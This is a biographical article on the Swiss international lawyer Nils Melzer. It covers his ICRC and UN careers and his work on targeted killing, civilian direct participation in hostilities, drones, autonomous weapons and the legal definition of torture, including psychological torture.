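# Nils Melzer: career and main works of a Swiss international lawyer

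## Posts held, from Zurich and the Red Cross to the United Nations and back

Nils Melzer (born 1970) is a Swiss international lawyer who works on the law of war and the prohibition of torture. Specialists know him for a 2008 book on targeted killing and for guidance he wrote at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on when civilians lose their protection from attack. He became known to a much larger public in 2019, when, as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on torture, he took up the case of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. He has worked for the ICRC twice and held the UN post in between. The ICRC raises most of its complaints with governments in private, while the Special Rapporteur is supposed to speak out publicly.

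### The law and the institutions

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part, such as civilians, the wounded and prisoners. It applies to both sides, whoever started the war. Its core is the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which succeeded a first convention of 1864. Eva Svoboda, who later took over Melzer's department at the ICRC, pointed out in *The 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent* (2025) that every state has ratified them.

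Human rights law sets out what a state owes the people under its power, in peacetime as well as in war. Both it and international humanitarian law (IHL) forbid torture. In an October 2016 interview with the Association for the Prevention of Torture, a non-governmental organisation, Melzer said that once violence crosses the threshold of armed conflict, IHL becomes the main frame of reference, though human rights law still applies. He saw practical advantages in this, because IHL was written for war, so its rules tend to suit wartime conditions better, and because it formally binds armed groups as well as states. A rebel force that tortures its prisoners is breaking IHL, even though only states can join the Geneva Conventions.

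The ICRC is a neutral body based in Geneva, mandated by those conventions to protect and assist victims of armed conflict. Its field staff, known as delegates, visit prisoners, organise relief, look for the missing and talk to commanders about what the law requires. It also acts as a go-between, such as when it took representatives of the FARC-EP guerrillas to Cuba during the negotiations that led to Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, as Svoboda recounted in *The ICRC's approach to peace* (2025). The ICRC has reported having 18,000 staff in more than 100 countries and a yearly budget of over 2.1 billion US dollars.

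A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate and report on one subject. The post on torture dates from 1985. Melzer said in Kantor's profile *Nils Melzer* that he visited countries to assess their laws and talk to prisoners, and wrote thematic reports for the UN General Assembly and the Human Rights Council. He also dealt with daily requests to intervene for people who might face torture, corporal punishment or extradition to a place where they would be ill-treated. The mandate covers all 193 UN member states, including those that never signed the treaty against torture, and victims and their families can approach the rapporteur directly. But a rapporteur can only make recommendations, and cannot visit a country without its government's invitation.

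### From Zurich to the United Nations

Melzer earned his doctorate in law summa cum laude at the University of Zurich, according to *Nils Melzer*, his contributor biography on the law and security website Just Security. He told Kantor that he had never planned to become a human rights lawyer. He had wanted to be an astronaut and look at the Earth from the moon, and had come to think that human rights law gave him much the same view.

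His posts overlap a good deal from 2016 onwards, which is easier to see in a table than in a sentence.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1999–2011 | ICRC: delegate, deputy head of delegation, legal adviser |
| 2011–2013 | Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law, Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights |
| Between 2011 and 2016, exact dates unclear | Research director at a human rights centre of the University of Zurich; senior fellow and programme adviser at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy |
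| 2015–2016 | Senior security policy adviser, Swiss foreign ministry |
| March 2016 to at least February 2022 | Human Rights Chair, Geneva Academy |
| 1 November 2016 to 31 March 2022 | UN Special Rapporteur on torture |
| From 1 April 2017 | Professor of international law, University of Glasgow |
| 2019–2022 | Vice-president, International Institute of Humanitarian Law, Sanremo |
| 1 July 2022 to 2024 or early 2025 | ICRC Director of International Law, Policy and Humanitarian Diplomacy |

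Melzer's first period at the ICRC was the longest stretch of his career. The University of Glasgow's *UN Special Rapporteur on Torture joins the School* (2017) says he spent twelve years there, in "various conflict zones" and at headquarters in Geneva. Neither that announcement nor the ICRC's short biographies of him name the countries. Melzer has talked mainly about what the period taught him. He told the Association for the Prevention of Torture that he gained a solid grounding in method for the UN job from visiting detainees and from working under "completely unrealistic expectations" from victims, families, authorities, armed groups and the press. He coped by sticking to a clear method and concentrating on cases where he could add something that other organisations could not.

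He gave a more personal account in Demeyere's *Interview with Nils Melzer* (2024), published in the ICRC's journal, the *International Review of the Red Cross*, of which Bruno Demeyere is editor-in-chief. Melzer said a delegate has to digest the horrors of war without turning cynical, and he described the Red Cross principles as a compass. Neutrality, he said, kept him from getting caught up emotionally in the politics behind the suffering around him. When needs far exceeded what his team could supply, he relied on impartiality, which puts the most urgent need first, to decide whom to help. He used independence as a reminder not to take short cuts that might compromise the mission. He credited humanity, the principle of relieving suffering wherever it occurs, with keeping him sane. The interview is better evidence of how he understands the work than of what he did, because he was a serving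 director answering a question about the principles in his employer's journal, and he mentioned no particular place or incident.

As a legal adviser in Geneva, Melzer moved from applying the rules to interpreting them. His book on targeted killing, which grew out of his doctorate, and the ICRC guidance both date from the end of this first period. After leaving in 2011, he worked for about five years in universities, a policy institute and government. He was research director of a Zurich institution probably called the Competence Centre for Human Rights, the name given by the University of Glasgow and Just Security. That name appeared in print soonest after he held the job, and it is close to Melzer's own wording in 2016, "Swiss Competence Center for Human Rights". The ICRC's *Nils Melzer*, a contributor's biography, calls the institution the Centre for Business and Human Rights, and the ICRC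 page about its directors calls it the Centre for Human Rights.

At the Geneva Centre for Security Policy his subject was "emerging security challenges", and at the foreign ministry he worked in the security policy division of the Political Directorate. The University of Glasgow also lists advisory mandates from the Swiss Military Academy, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, the International Telecommunication Union, the German Bundestag and the European Parliament. He sat on the transitional steering committee for an international code of conduct for private security companies. Most of this work concerned soldiers, weapons and contractors. When he took up the torture mandate he had direct experience of prisons, but as a lawyer he was known mainly for his work on the use of force.

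The Geneva Academy made him its Human Rights Chair in March 2016. On 30 September the Human Rights Council appointed him Special Rapporteur, and he took over from Juan Méndez on 1 November. Because the UN does not pay its rapporteurs, he needed other posts. He kept the Geneva chair, added the Glasgow professorship the following spring and later became vice-president of the Sanremo institute, which specialises in international humanitarian law.

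### Leaving the UN early

On 3 February 2022 the ICRC (2022) announced a new executive team that included Melzer, who was to run one of six reorganised departments. Recruitment had begun the previous September. Melzer said that he would leave the UN on 31 March, six months before his mandate was due to end. Swissinfo's *Swiss UN torture rapporteur to leave mandate early* reports that the two positions were "incompatible". He told the German press agency DPA that the UN role was public, meant to mobilise people, and called for straight talking, whereas the ICRC relied on confidentiality and long private conversations. On Twitter he wrote that he was resigning to avoid "any perceived conflict of interest" or any contradiction in public position, advocacy or confidentiality.

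The overlap in dates explains only part of this. His ICRC job began on 1 July, so he would have held both posts for the summer if he had served out his UN mandate. To avoid that, he had to leave the UN post by the end of June. He left three months earlier, and the word "perceived" suggests why. A rapporteur who publicly accuses a government in April is in a difficult position if he asks that government for a confidential hearing on behalf of the ICRC in July, even if he never holds both posts at once. Swissinfo noted that he had been outspoken as rapporteur about Assange and about the solitary confinement of a prisoner in Zurich, a case in which he also criticised the Swiss foreign ministry, his former employer.

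### Neutrality and confidentiality

The *Interview with Nils Melzer* is mainly about what the ICRC's method demands and why. Melzer defined neutrality there as not taking sides in hostilities or joining in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. He denied that this amounts to moral indifference and defended it on practical grounds. Delegates work in places where armed people decide who gets through, and they need those people's trust to pass. If the ICRC sided with one belligerent, the other would treat it as hostile, and it would lose safe access to everyone in that party's territory. Refusing to choose between the parties therefore allows it to "side with all the victims of that conflict".

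Melzer distinguished confidentiality from neutrality. The ICRC is neutral between the warring parties, but he said it is never neutral about violations of IHL. It takes them up with the responsible authorities, usually in private and one to one. His reason for this confidentiality was again access. If the ICRC routinely published evidence of violations, parties to the conflict would see its delegates as potential witnesses in criminal trials, and might shut them out or threaten them.

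Neutrality between belligerents has no exceptions, but confidentiality, he said, is "more nuanced and conditional". The ICRC reserves the right to denounce violations publicly in exceptional circumstances, but only when the protection of the victims requires it and all other means have failed or have no prospect of preventing or ending the violations. Neither rule stops the organisation from taking a public position on purely humanitarian controversies or on how to interpret and develop IHL, which was a large part of his own department's work.

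These conditions leave a great deal to the ICRC's judgement. Only the ICRC and the government concerned know what they have said to each other, so an outsider can hardly tell whether private talks have failed. Melzer did not address that problem. When Demeyere asked about criticism of neutrality, he answered that war produces fear, pain and anger, and that people in such distress naturally want to take sides and can mistake the ICRC's restraint for a concession to their enemy. This plausibly explains public anger, but it is less of an answer to someone who has calmly concluded that private talks with a persistent violator achieve nothing. The ICRC's power to denounce matters more to that critic than the psychology, but how much it matters depends on how often the ICRC uses it, which by Melzer's own account is rarely.

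He also thought misinformation had strengthened the case for discretion. As distorted stories fill public debate, he said, confidential conversations become more valuable to the authorities as a source of reliable information. He conceded that false stories about the ICRC can endanger its staff and cut off its access. The ICRC depends on states for funding, and he argued that because its mandate comes from the Geneva Conventions, the states that joined them share responsibility for keeping it independent and solvent.

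### The end of the directorship

The ICRC appointed Melzer and his fellow directors for four years from 1 July 2022, but he left before the term ended. A copy of the ICRC's directorate page saved in July 2024 includes him, and the interview with Demeyere, published on 19 September 2024, gives his title as director. However, the interview may have been ready well before it was published, since its notes date from June.

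By the end of October 2024, Svoboda was doing Melzer's job. A photo caption that the ICRC (2024) dated 29 October describes her as interim director of his department. A second caption, from the ICRC (2025), gives her the same title at the Council of Delegates, a meeting of the organisations in the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, to which the ICRC belongs. This caption is dated 27 January 2025, but that is probably a mistake, since the Council prepared for the Movement's International Conference, held in Geneva from 28 to 31 October 2024.

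*The ICRC's approach to peace*, published on 24 February 2025, listed Svoboda as Director of International Law, Policy and Archives, without the word "interim", so she could no longer be seen as only standing in for an absent colleague. She had the same title in the interview on the International Conference that came out in March.

However, a copy of the ICRC directorate page saved in November 2025 still lists Melzer under his old title, which is evidence that he had not left. The most likely explanation is that nobody had updated the page recently. It includes a director of operations who took office on 1 September 2024, so someone revised it around then and kept Melzer on it. This is consistent with a departure in autumn 2024 but does not prove one. None of these documents gives the date he left or the reason. The new director of operations replaced Martin Schüepp, who had joined the directorate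 with Melzer in 2022 and also left his post before the four years were up. This does not explain either man's departure.

The ICRC has since combined legal affairs, Melzer's old area, with relations inside the Movement, which a different director handled in his time. In autumn 2025 it advertised the new post, *Director of International Law & Movement Partnerships*, to start in June or July 2026, when the original terms ran out. The ICRC (2026) organisation chart for June 2026 shows the position, and standcom.ch's *Cordula Droege* names Droege as its holder.

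Melzer's work since he left is less clear. The biography printed with the September 2024 interview lists him as an affiliate professor at Glasgow, a looser connection to the university than the professorship it announced in 2017. It is unclear whether he still has that title or what post he holds now.

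## Writings on who may be killed in war, and on drones, cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Before he took up the torture mandate, Melzer wrote mostly about when a state may deliberately kill a particular person. He first answered this question in full in his book *Targeted Killing in International Law* (2008). In 2009 it shared the Paul Guggenheim Prize, which the Geneva Graduate Institute awards for work in international law. Melzer was an ICRC legal adviser at the time, but he wrote the book in a personal capacity.

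### Two sets of rules for killing

A targeted killing is the deliberate, premeditated killing of a selected person who is not in the custody of those targeting him. Melzer argued that such a killing falls under one of two sets of rules, which he called the paradigms of law enforcement and hostilities. The law enforcement rules cover anyone who is not a legitimate military target, even if soldiers are hunting him during a war.

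Under the law enforcement rules, a state may use lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life and arrest or lesser force would not work. The harm must be in proportion to the danger. Those in charge must plan the operation to make killing unlikely, and national law must specify in advance when officers may shoot. Officers may never kill a suspect as punishment for past crimes. Few premeditated killings can meet these conditions, though a police marksman's shot at a hostage-taker who is about to kill a hostage might.

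The rules on hostilities are much looser. They cover attacks on legitimate military targets in an armed conflict, and the target need not be threatening anyone. The attacker may cause civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend, if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage he expects. He must still check that he has the right target, avoid treachery and forbidden weapons, and not attack a person who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

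Melzer argued that even under these looser rules, states could not kill enemy fighters without restriction. Because a targeted killing singles out one person, he called for a "microscopic" reading of the law of hostilities, in which the attacker has to justify that particular death. This idea later caused most of the controversy over his ICRC guidance.

Under the two paradigms, much depends on who counts as a military target. Soldiers are easy to classify, but civilians who fight part-time or help others to fight are harder, and no treaty defines when they become targets. Melzer's 2010 slides, *Clarifying the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, list uncertainty over which paradigm applies to hostile civilians as one reason for the ICRC's project.

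### When civilians lose their protection

Two protocols added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977 protect civilians from attack except while they "take a direct part in hostilities". In 2003 the ICRC and the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, set out to clarify that phrase. They held five meetings up to 2008, each with 40 to 50 experts from armed forces, governments, universities and non-governmental organisations, who attended in a private capacity. Melzer was responsible for the process from 2004. He wrote most of the working papers and the resulting *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009).

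The Guidance consists of ten recommendations with commentary. It does not bind states, and the ICRC took sole responsibility for it. According to *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), the discussions were contentious and reached no consensus. Some experts withdrew their names when they saw the final draft, and the ICRC, unusually, published the Guidance without naming any participants. Michael Schmitt, a law professor who had written one of the founding papers, withdrew his name but still found "much to recommend the document", as he wrote in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*.

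Melzer set three tests, and an act must pass all of them to count as direct participation.

He called the first requirement the threshold of harm. The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity or, failing that, to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. Military harm can be minor and need not injure anyone. A civilian who clears enemy mines or taps the high command's telephones reaches the threshold, while one who refuses to act as an informer does not. Cutting off a town's electricity also falls short if it has no military effect and is unlikely to kill or injure anyone.

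The test of direct causation is harder to apply. The act must cause the harm in one step, so building up a party's capacity to fight is not enough. The test therefore excludes people who finance an army, feed it or make its weapons, even though it could not fight without them. It includes one of several lookouts at an ambush, even if the ambush would have succeeded without him. Similarly, planting a roadside bomb is direct participation, while assembling it in a workshop is indirect.

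Taken literally, the one-step rule would leave out most people in a modern military operation. Melzer gave the example of a drone strike, which can involve a remote pilot, people who mark the target, aircrews who collect data, missile specialists, radio operators and a commander. Few of them cause the harm on their own. He therefore added that an act also counts if it is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes the harm directly.

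The third test, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to harm one party to the conflict in support of another, so police who exchange fire with bank robbers in a war zone are not taking part in the war. The test depends on the purpose of the act rather than the person's private motives, so even a child or someone forced to fight can lose protection. Melzer made an exception for people who are completely unaware of the role they are playing, such as a driver who does not know that his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb.

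He uses the example of a civilian driving an ammunition truck to show how causation affects whether a civilian may be attacked. A driver delivering to an active firing position at the front is almost certainly part of the fighting, and the enemy may attack him. A driver taking ammunition from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, is too far removed from its use and keeps his protection. The truck is a military target on both journeys, but only the second driver's probable death counts as civilian harm, which the attacker must weigh against the value of destroying the load. That driver may therefore die lawfully in an attack on his truck, but nobody may target him after he has parked it and gone home.

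Civilians lose protection only while they prepare for a hostile act, travel to or from it, or carry it out. A farmer who fights at night would therefore regain protection each day. Melzer addressed this problem with the concept of a "continuous combat function". Someone whose lasting role in an armed group is to take a direct part in hostilities is no longer a civilian, and the enemy may attack him at any time until he gives up that role. This covers commanders and planners, and it can cover a trained recruit who has yet to carry out an attack. It excludes recruiters, financiers, propagandists and arms smugglers, who remain civilians unless they also fight. If someone's role is in doubt, the attacker must presume that the person is protected.

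### The 2010 exchange

In spring 2010 Melzer and four critics debated the Guidance in a forum in the NYU Journal of International Law and Politics, which the journal introduced in *New Issue* (2010). All four critics had been military officers: Kenneth Watkin of Canada; Bill Boothby of Britain's Royal Air Force; W. Hays Parks, a retired colonel who worked for the US Defense Department's top lawyer; and Schmitt, who had been a US Air Force lawyer before he became a professor. Nobody in the forum was there to argue that Melzer had made civilians too easy to kill. Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, who introduced the forum, noted that the criticism came from the side of military necessity and that other perspectives, such as human rights, were missing.

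Watkin objected that the Guidance's definition of armed groups makes the two sides fight on unequal terms, because a cook in a government army is a lawful target as a soldier, while a cook in a rebel force is a civilian. Melzer had compared the rebel cook with the contractors and civilian employees who accompany regular armies and also keep their protection from attack. The comparison is reasonable but does not remove the inequality, because governments enlist many of their cooks and drivers, which makes them targets, while an armed group with no formal membership never has to enlist its own.

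Schmitt's objections concerned the three tests. He thought the causation test too narrow, particularly where it protects people who assemble roadside bombs, and he wanted the belligerent nexus to cover acts that either support one party or harm the other. Melzer argued that a looser standard, such as "materially facilitating harm", would turn the whole war effort into direct participation and expose much of the population to attack. This is a strong argument against loosening the test in general, but it is weaker for bomb-makers, whose work is only a few causal steps from the explosion. Melzer recorded that the experts had remained divided over bomb-makers.

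Boothby objected that if protection returns after every attack, a civilian who fights regularly can go through a "revolving door" and be safe at home between attacks, which is unfair to soldiers, who have no such protection. Melzer defended the revolving door as a deliberate part of the law. He argued that troops cannot reliably know whether a man ploughing a field has fought repeatedly and means to do so again, and that if they were allowed to shoot on such a guess, they would kill many people who had never fought. How far the two differed depends on how many regular fighters would count as having a continuous combat function and so lose the benefit of the revolving door anyway.

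Melzer replied to his four critics in *Keeping the Balance between Military Necessity and Humanity*. Parks's criticism most needed an answer, because he objected to the whole of section IX.

### Capture or kill

In section IX Melzer took up the idea behind the "microscopic" reading. Even against a lawful target, he wrote, the kind and degree of force "must not exceed what is actually necessary" for a legitimate military purpose. His example was an unarmed civilian in a restaurant who uses a mobile phone to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. This is direct participation, so the civilian is a lawful target. But if the other side firmly controls the area and its troops can arrest the civilian at no extra risk to themselves or anyone nearby, they should not kill. He accepted that section IX would hardly ever add anything to the existing rules in a large battle between organised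 forces.

Parks called his article *No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect*. Sean Watts gives the fullest summary of it in *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*, written for the Lieber Institute, a law of war centre at the US military academy at West Point. Parks held that the rule on who is a target already takes military necessity into account, so once a person is a combatant or takes a direct part in hostilities, the attacker need not show separately that he had to kill. He thought that section IX brought police rules into war. He also drew on his knowledge of ballistics to argue that rifle rounds often fail to stop a man, so soldiers who try to use graduated force will get themselves killed.

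Parks also attacked what Watts calls "an influential study of targeted killing", almost certainly Melzer's own book, for applying a treaty definition of military objectives to people, when states had written it for objects. Parks seems to have won this point, because the definition reportedly appeared in drafts of section IX but is not in the published text.

Watts's other objections are weaker against the text Melzer finally published. Watts describes section IX as allowing lethal force only when circumstances "absolutely require" it, but Melzer's wording was milder. He denied that there is a general duty to capture, and said that troops can hardly be expected to take additional risks to capture an enemy alive. He ruled out killing only where there is "manifestly" no need for it. That also answers much of the argument from ballistics, since a soldier in a firefight is not in such a situation.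 Watts adds that section IX was reportedly a late and unexpected addition. That may be true of the text, but its footnotes cite reports of meetings that discussed the question from 2004 onwards.

A narrow disagreement remains over whether soldiers may shoot an enemy fighter whom they could arrest safely and with equal effect. Melzer recorded that none of the experts had claimed they could. Goodman later gave the case against such killing a firmer basis in treaty law. In *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013) he concluded that states had agreed to restraints on deadly force when they negotiated the first 1977 protocol. He wrote on Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, that manifestly unnecessary killing is a form of the "superfluous injury" that the protocol forbids. Several military law specialists disagreed. In a later Lawfare reply, Goodman said that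 their position amounted to allowing a killing with no military benefit, and that they had not answered the flaws he had found in Parks's article. This is an opponent's summary of their view, but it suggests that the common ground Melzer had recorded was no longer secure.

### How states and courts have responded

States have used the Guidance selectively. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, noted that some had reacted hesitantly, and he called for a conference to discuss the Guidance and possibly revise it. The United States took a different approach in its Law of War Manual, which Krebsbach's *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) compares with the ICRC's approach. As the title suggests, the American method is to weigh all the facts of a case instead of applying three fixed tests.

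Watts thought that "a truce of sorts" had settled over the subject. Scholars use the Guidance as a common starting point, except for section IX and some passages on continuous combat function, while influential military doctrine puts more weight on how important a civilian's contribution is to the enemy. He argued that the military approach better explains why everyone regards a scout as a target, since several other people have to act before a scout's report kills anyone. Melzer had dealt with that case, however, by treating tactical intelligence passed to attacking forces as an integral part of the attack.

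The main court ruling on the issue covered in section IX came before the Guidance. In December 2006 Israel's High Court of Justice held that the army may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means. It added that arrest is not always possible and that soldiers need not run too great a risk to attempt it. Melzer cited the judgment in support of his position. It helps his case, but it concerned occupied territory, where an army has the control that makes arrests feasible.

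### Cyber operations

Melzer had already covered hacking in the Guidance, under which interfering with a military computer network can reach the threshold of harm. He returned to the subject in *Cyberwarfare and International Law* (2011), a paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). IHL defines an attack as an act of violence, so it is unclear whether the rules on attacks cover an operation that disables a system without breaking anything. Melzer argued that the legal restraints apply to any operation that forms part of the hostilities, violent or not. His approach still leaves out some operations, such as a hack that cuts off civilian electricity with no military effect and no likely deaths, injuries or destruction, because his own definition of hostilities excludes them.

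He was also in the group of experts who wrote the *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013) under Schmitt's direction, at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual defined a cyber attack more narrowly, as an operation likely to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. On civilians who take part in cyber operations, the group generally accepted Melzer's three tests, which Schmitt had criticised in print three years earlier.

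### Drones and autonomous weapons

The European Parliament's human rights subcommittee commissioned Melzer's longest work on robotic weapons, *Human Rights Implications of the Usage of Drones and Unmanned Robots in Warfare* (2013). The opinions in it are his alone. He estimated that CIA drones had carried out about 350 attacks in Pakistan between 2004 and 2012 and killed 2,000 to 3,000 people. Though armed drones already existed, he wrote that their systematic use to kill pre-selected individuals in other countries was new. His first book had been about such killings.

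He sorted robotic weapons by how much a person controls them.

| Category | What the human does |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Orders each attack in real time |
| Human on the loop | Watches the machine select and attack targets, and can override it |
| Human out of the loop | Has no real-time control over the search for targets or the attack |

Every drone then in service was in the first group. Melzer concluded that for the foreseeable future armed drones could lawfully use force only with the direct involvement of a human controller, because no drone could reliably tell a civilian from a fighter, take precautions against mistakes, or judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. He expected fully autonomous drones to be several decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than he assumed, but his legal standard does not depend on that forecast, since a state that wants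 to remove the human controller would still have to show that the machine can make those judgements.

Melzer was sceptical of human supervision as a safeguard. A person who has a few seconds to approve or stop a machine's decision cannot review the data behind it. He pointed to the American, German and Israeli systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells. People supervise them in theory, but the systems work only in fully automatic mode because a human would react too late. Moving a human from "in the loop" (approving each decision) to "on the loop" (supervising and able to intervene) can therefore remove most of the control while appearing to keep it. Melzer considered these systems highly effective, but also a warning of what civilians might suffer if armies used such weapons where they could not contain the effects.

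Melzer asked whether a state could plead *force majeure* when an autonomous robot does something unexpected. This is the defence that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made the state break the law. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state cannot use this defence if it accepted the risk beforehand, so a government that knowingly fields an unpredictable weapon would struggle to plead it. Melzer also wanted independent oversight of how states use unmanned weapons, with secrecy only where security requires it.

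He recommended that the European Union make the rule of law for unmanned weapons a declared priority of its foreign policy and start talks between governments on the legal and ethical limits. He said it should then seek either a binding treaty or a voluntary code to restrict certain systems, depending on what governments could agree on. He did not propose an immediate ban, but the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wanted one, published a synopsis of the study within weeks and highlighted its conclusion on human control.

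In 2014 Melzer returned to the subject when he co-wrote *Policy Guidance: Autonomy in Defence Systems* for the armed forces, as part of a multinational military project linked to NATO. His ICRC handbook, *International Humanitarian Law: A Comprehensive Introduction* (2016), is a general guide to the field.

In 2021, the year before Melzer returned to the ICRC as a director, the organisation took a stricter position on autonomous weapons than he had in his 2013 advice. It called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and those that target people, and to place binding limits on the rest.

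## UN Special Rapporteur on torture, 2016 to 2022

Melzer became Special Rapporteur in November 2016. The law on lethal force, his earlier subject, allows states to kill people under certain conditions, but the ban on torture binds every state without exception, even in war, a public emergency or the face of a terrorist threat. He had to press governments to obey a rule they all claimed to accept, and he had no power to compel them.

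### Letters, visits and reports

Most of the rapporteur's work consists of letters to governments, which the UN calls communications. The rapporteur first decides whether the information he has received is credible enough to act on. Melzer (2021), in *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*, listed criteria that a predecessor set out in the 1990s. They include whether the source is reliable, whether the account is consistent, and whether it fits other cases from the same country. The rapporteur also considers whether national law makes torture easier, for example by letting the police hold people for long periods without outside contact.

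If the rapporteur decides to act, he writes to the foreign minister, often jointly with other UN experts. He sends an urgent appeal when someone is still in danger and an allegation letter about abuse that has already happened. Formally, he only asks for clarification and protective measures, without accusing anyone. The letter stays confidential for 60 days, and then the UN publishes it with any reply. Melzer sent 114 letters, alone or with others, in 2019, 207 in 2020 and 449 in the first eleven months of 2021. He told the Human Rights Council in early 2020 that he lacked the resources to deal with many of the requests he received, according to UN Geneva (2020).

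A government that agrees to a visit also accepts the UN's terms. The rapporteur may move freely, enter every place of detention and talk to prisoners in private, and the government must promise that nobody will suffer for speaking to him. He then reports to the Human Rights Council, and the government may comment. The rapporteur makes an average of two visits a year, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *Special Rapporteur on torture*, a guide to the mandate.

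The rapporteur's thematic reports do not bind states, but some have influenced later rules. Melzer's last report as rapporteur, *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2021), gave examples from his predecessors' time. A 2011 report on solitary confinement helped shape how the UN's standard rules for prisons, the Nelson Mandela Rules, define and ban prolonged solitary confinement. In 2016 Juan Méndez called for a protocol on questioning suspects without coercion, and five years later experts published a set of principles named after him.

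### The legal definition of torture

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* (1984) defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental". The purpose must be something like getting information or a confession, or punishing, intimidating or coercing the victim or someone else, or the reason must be based on discrimination. A public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, must inflict the suffering, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it.

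The article excludes suffering that comes only from lawful sanctions, such as the ordinary hardship of a prison sentence. Melzer read "lawful" to mean lawful under international law as well as national law, because otherwise a state could escape the ban by writing a cruel punishment into its criminal code.

Melzer and his predecessors also required that the victim be powerless, although the treaty does not mention this. They argued that all the purposes it lists presuppose a victim under the torturer's control. On this reading, a policeman who attacks a man who can still run away may be committing a crime but is not yet torturing him.

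The convention separately prohibits other "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". Melzer held that torture differs from such treatment in the perpetrator's intention and purpose and in the victim's powerlessness. He disagreed with people who take the difference to be one of severity, arguing that torture need not cause more pain.

### Thematic reports

Several of Melzer's reports apply the ban on torture outside police cells and interrogation rooms. In a 2017 report, he examined the force that police and other officials use against people who are not in custody. He included equipment such as body-worn devices that subdue a person at any distance with remote-controlled electric shocks.

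In a 2018 report on migration, Melzer argued that a state may be committing torture if it arbitrarily detains irregular migrants to deter or intimidate people. Later that year, for the seventieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, he contrasted the elaborate rules against torture with its continued use in every region.

In 2019 he wrote about corruption, which he linked to torture because both thrive where officials misuse their power and nobody effectively supervises them. His other report that year covered domestic violence, which he considered always cruel, inhuman or degrading in substance and which he said may amount to torture. Melzer held that states have a duty to protect people from private abusers and to investigate and redress the abuse, even though the convention requires official involvement.

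In 2020 he wrote one report on psychological methods of torture and another on why societies tolerate torture. He blamed this tolerance on a largely unconscious human tendency to suppress unwelcome information and moral dilemmas. One government replied that the second report offered no practical legal references, only a general recommendation to reform the system of government. In 2021 he reported on how well states cooperated with him, and then on how to hold individuals and institutions accountable for torture.

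### Psychological torture

Melzer presented his report on psychological methods, *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020), to the UN Human Rights Council. He wrote that states had invested heavily in methods that leave no visible injury, and pointed to the CIA's "mind control" experiments of 1953 to 1973. Many authorities still thought of real torture as physical. When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture, it said it understood mental suffering to mean "prolonged mental harm" from a limited list of causes. The Committee against Torture, which monitors the convention, rejected this definition as too narrow.

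Melzer defined psychological torture as methods meant to inflict severe mental suffering without using severe physical pain. The test is how the torturer produces the suffering. Waterboarding and painful stress positions are physical torture because they work through the body, even though waterboarding leaves no marks. A mock execution is psychological torture even if the terror makes the victim physically ill. The distinction does not affect the penalty or the seriousness of the crime. Melzer drew it to show that the ban on torture covers methods that cause no severe physical pain.

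In this report, Melzer defined powerlessness as the loss of any effective ability to resist or escape. Custody is the typical example, but he added incapacitating drugs, the loss of legal capacity, serious and immediate threats, and a violent partner's control at home. Depending on the circumstances, he also included bullying by a group, online bullying and persecution by the state. The treaty does not state powerlessness as a condition, and requiring it in principle narrows the definition of torture, but here it helped him extend that definition beyond prisons.

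He sorted the methods by the human need they attack. He offered the list as a practical aid, since real torturers combine methods.

| Need | Examples |
|---|---|
| Security | Threats, mock executions, exposure to feared animals |
| Self-determination | Erratic meals and sleep, absurd rules, forced participation in one's own torture |
| Dignity and identity | Constant surveillance, forced nudity, public exposure of intimate details |
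| Environmental orientation | Hooding, soundproof cells, constant light or noise below the level of pain |
| Social and emotional rapport | Solitary confinement, forced betrayal of friends or relatives |
| Communal trust | Arbitrary detention, with courts and complaints bodies that offer no real remedy |

Some of this was well established. Several courts and UN committees had accepted that inflicting fear can itself be torture, and the Nelson Mandela Rules prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. For the last need, communal trust, Melzer relied more on his own view. He argued that people can bear injustice if they can expect the authorities to correct it. When officials deliberately remove that prospect to punish or break a powerless person, they may be committing psychological torture. His example was a witness who refuses to testify. In his view, a fixed fine or prison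 term may be lawful, but open-ended detention until the witness gives in is torture, even if national law allows it.

He also asked courts to judge the treatment as a whole. Insults in a newspaper are not torture, but they may contribute to it when the state also detains the person arbitrarily, watches him constantly and denies him justice. Melzer called such a combination a "torturous environment", and had already applied this reasoning to Assange. The approach reflects how people experience prolonged abuse, but it also makes it harder to predict what counts as torture, because each official's actions may not be torture on their own. Melzer addressed this by requiring that each participant contribute knowingly and purposefully.

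Melzer wrote that merely negligent conduct is not torture, but his recommended definition of intention is looser. It covers a perpetrator who "should have known" that severe suffering would result, which is close to negligence.

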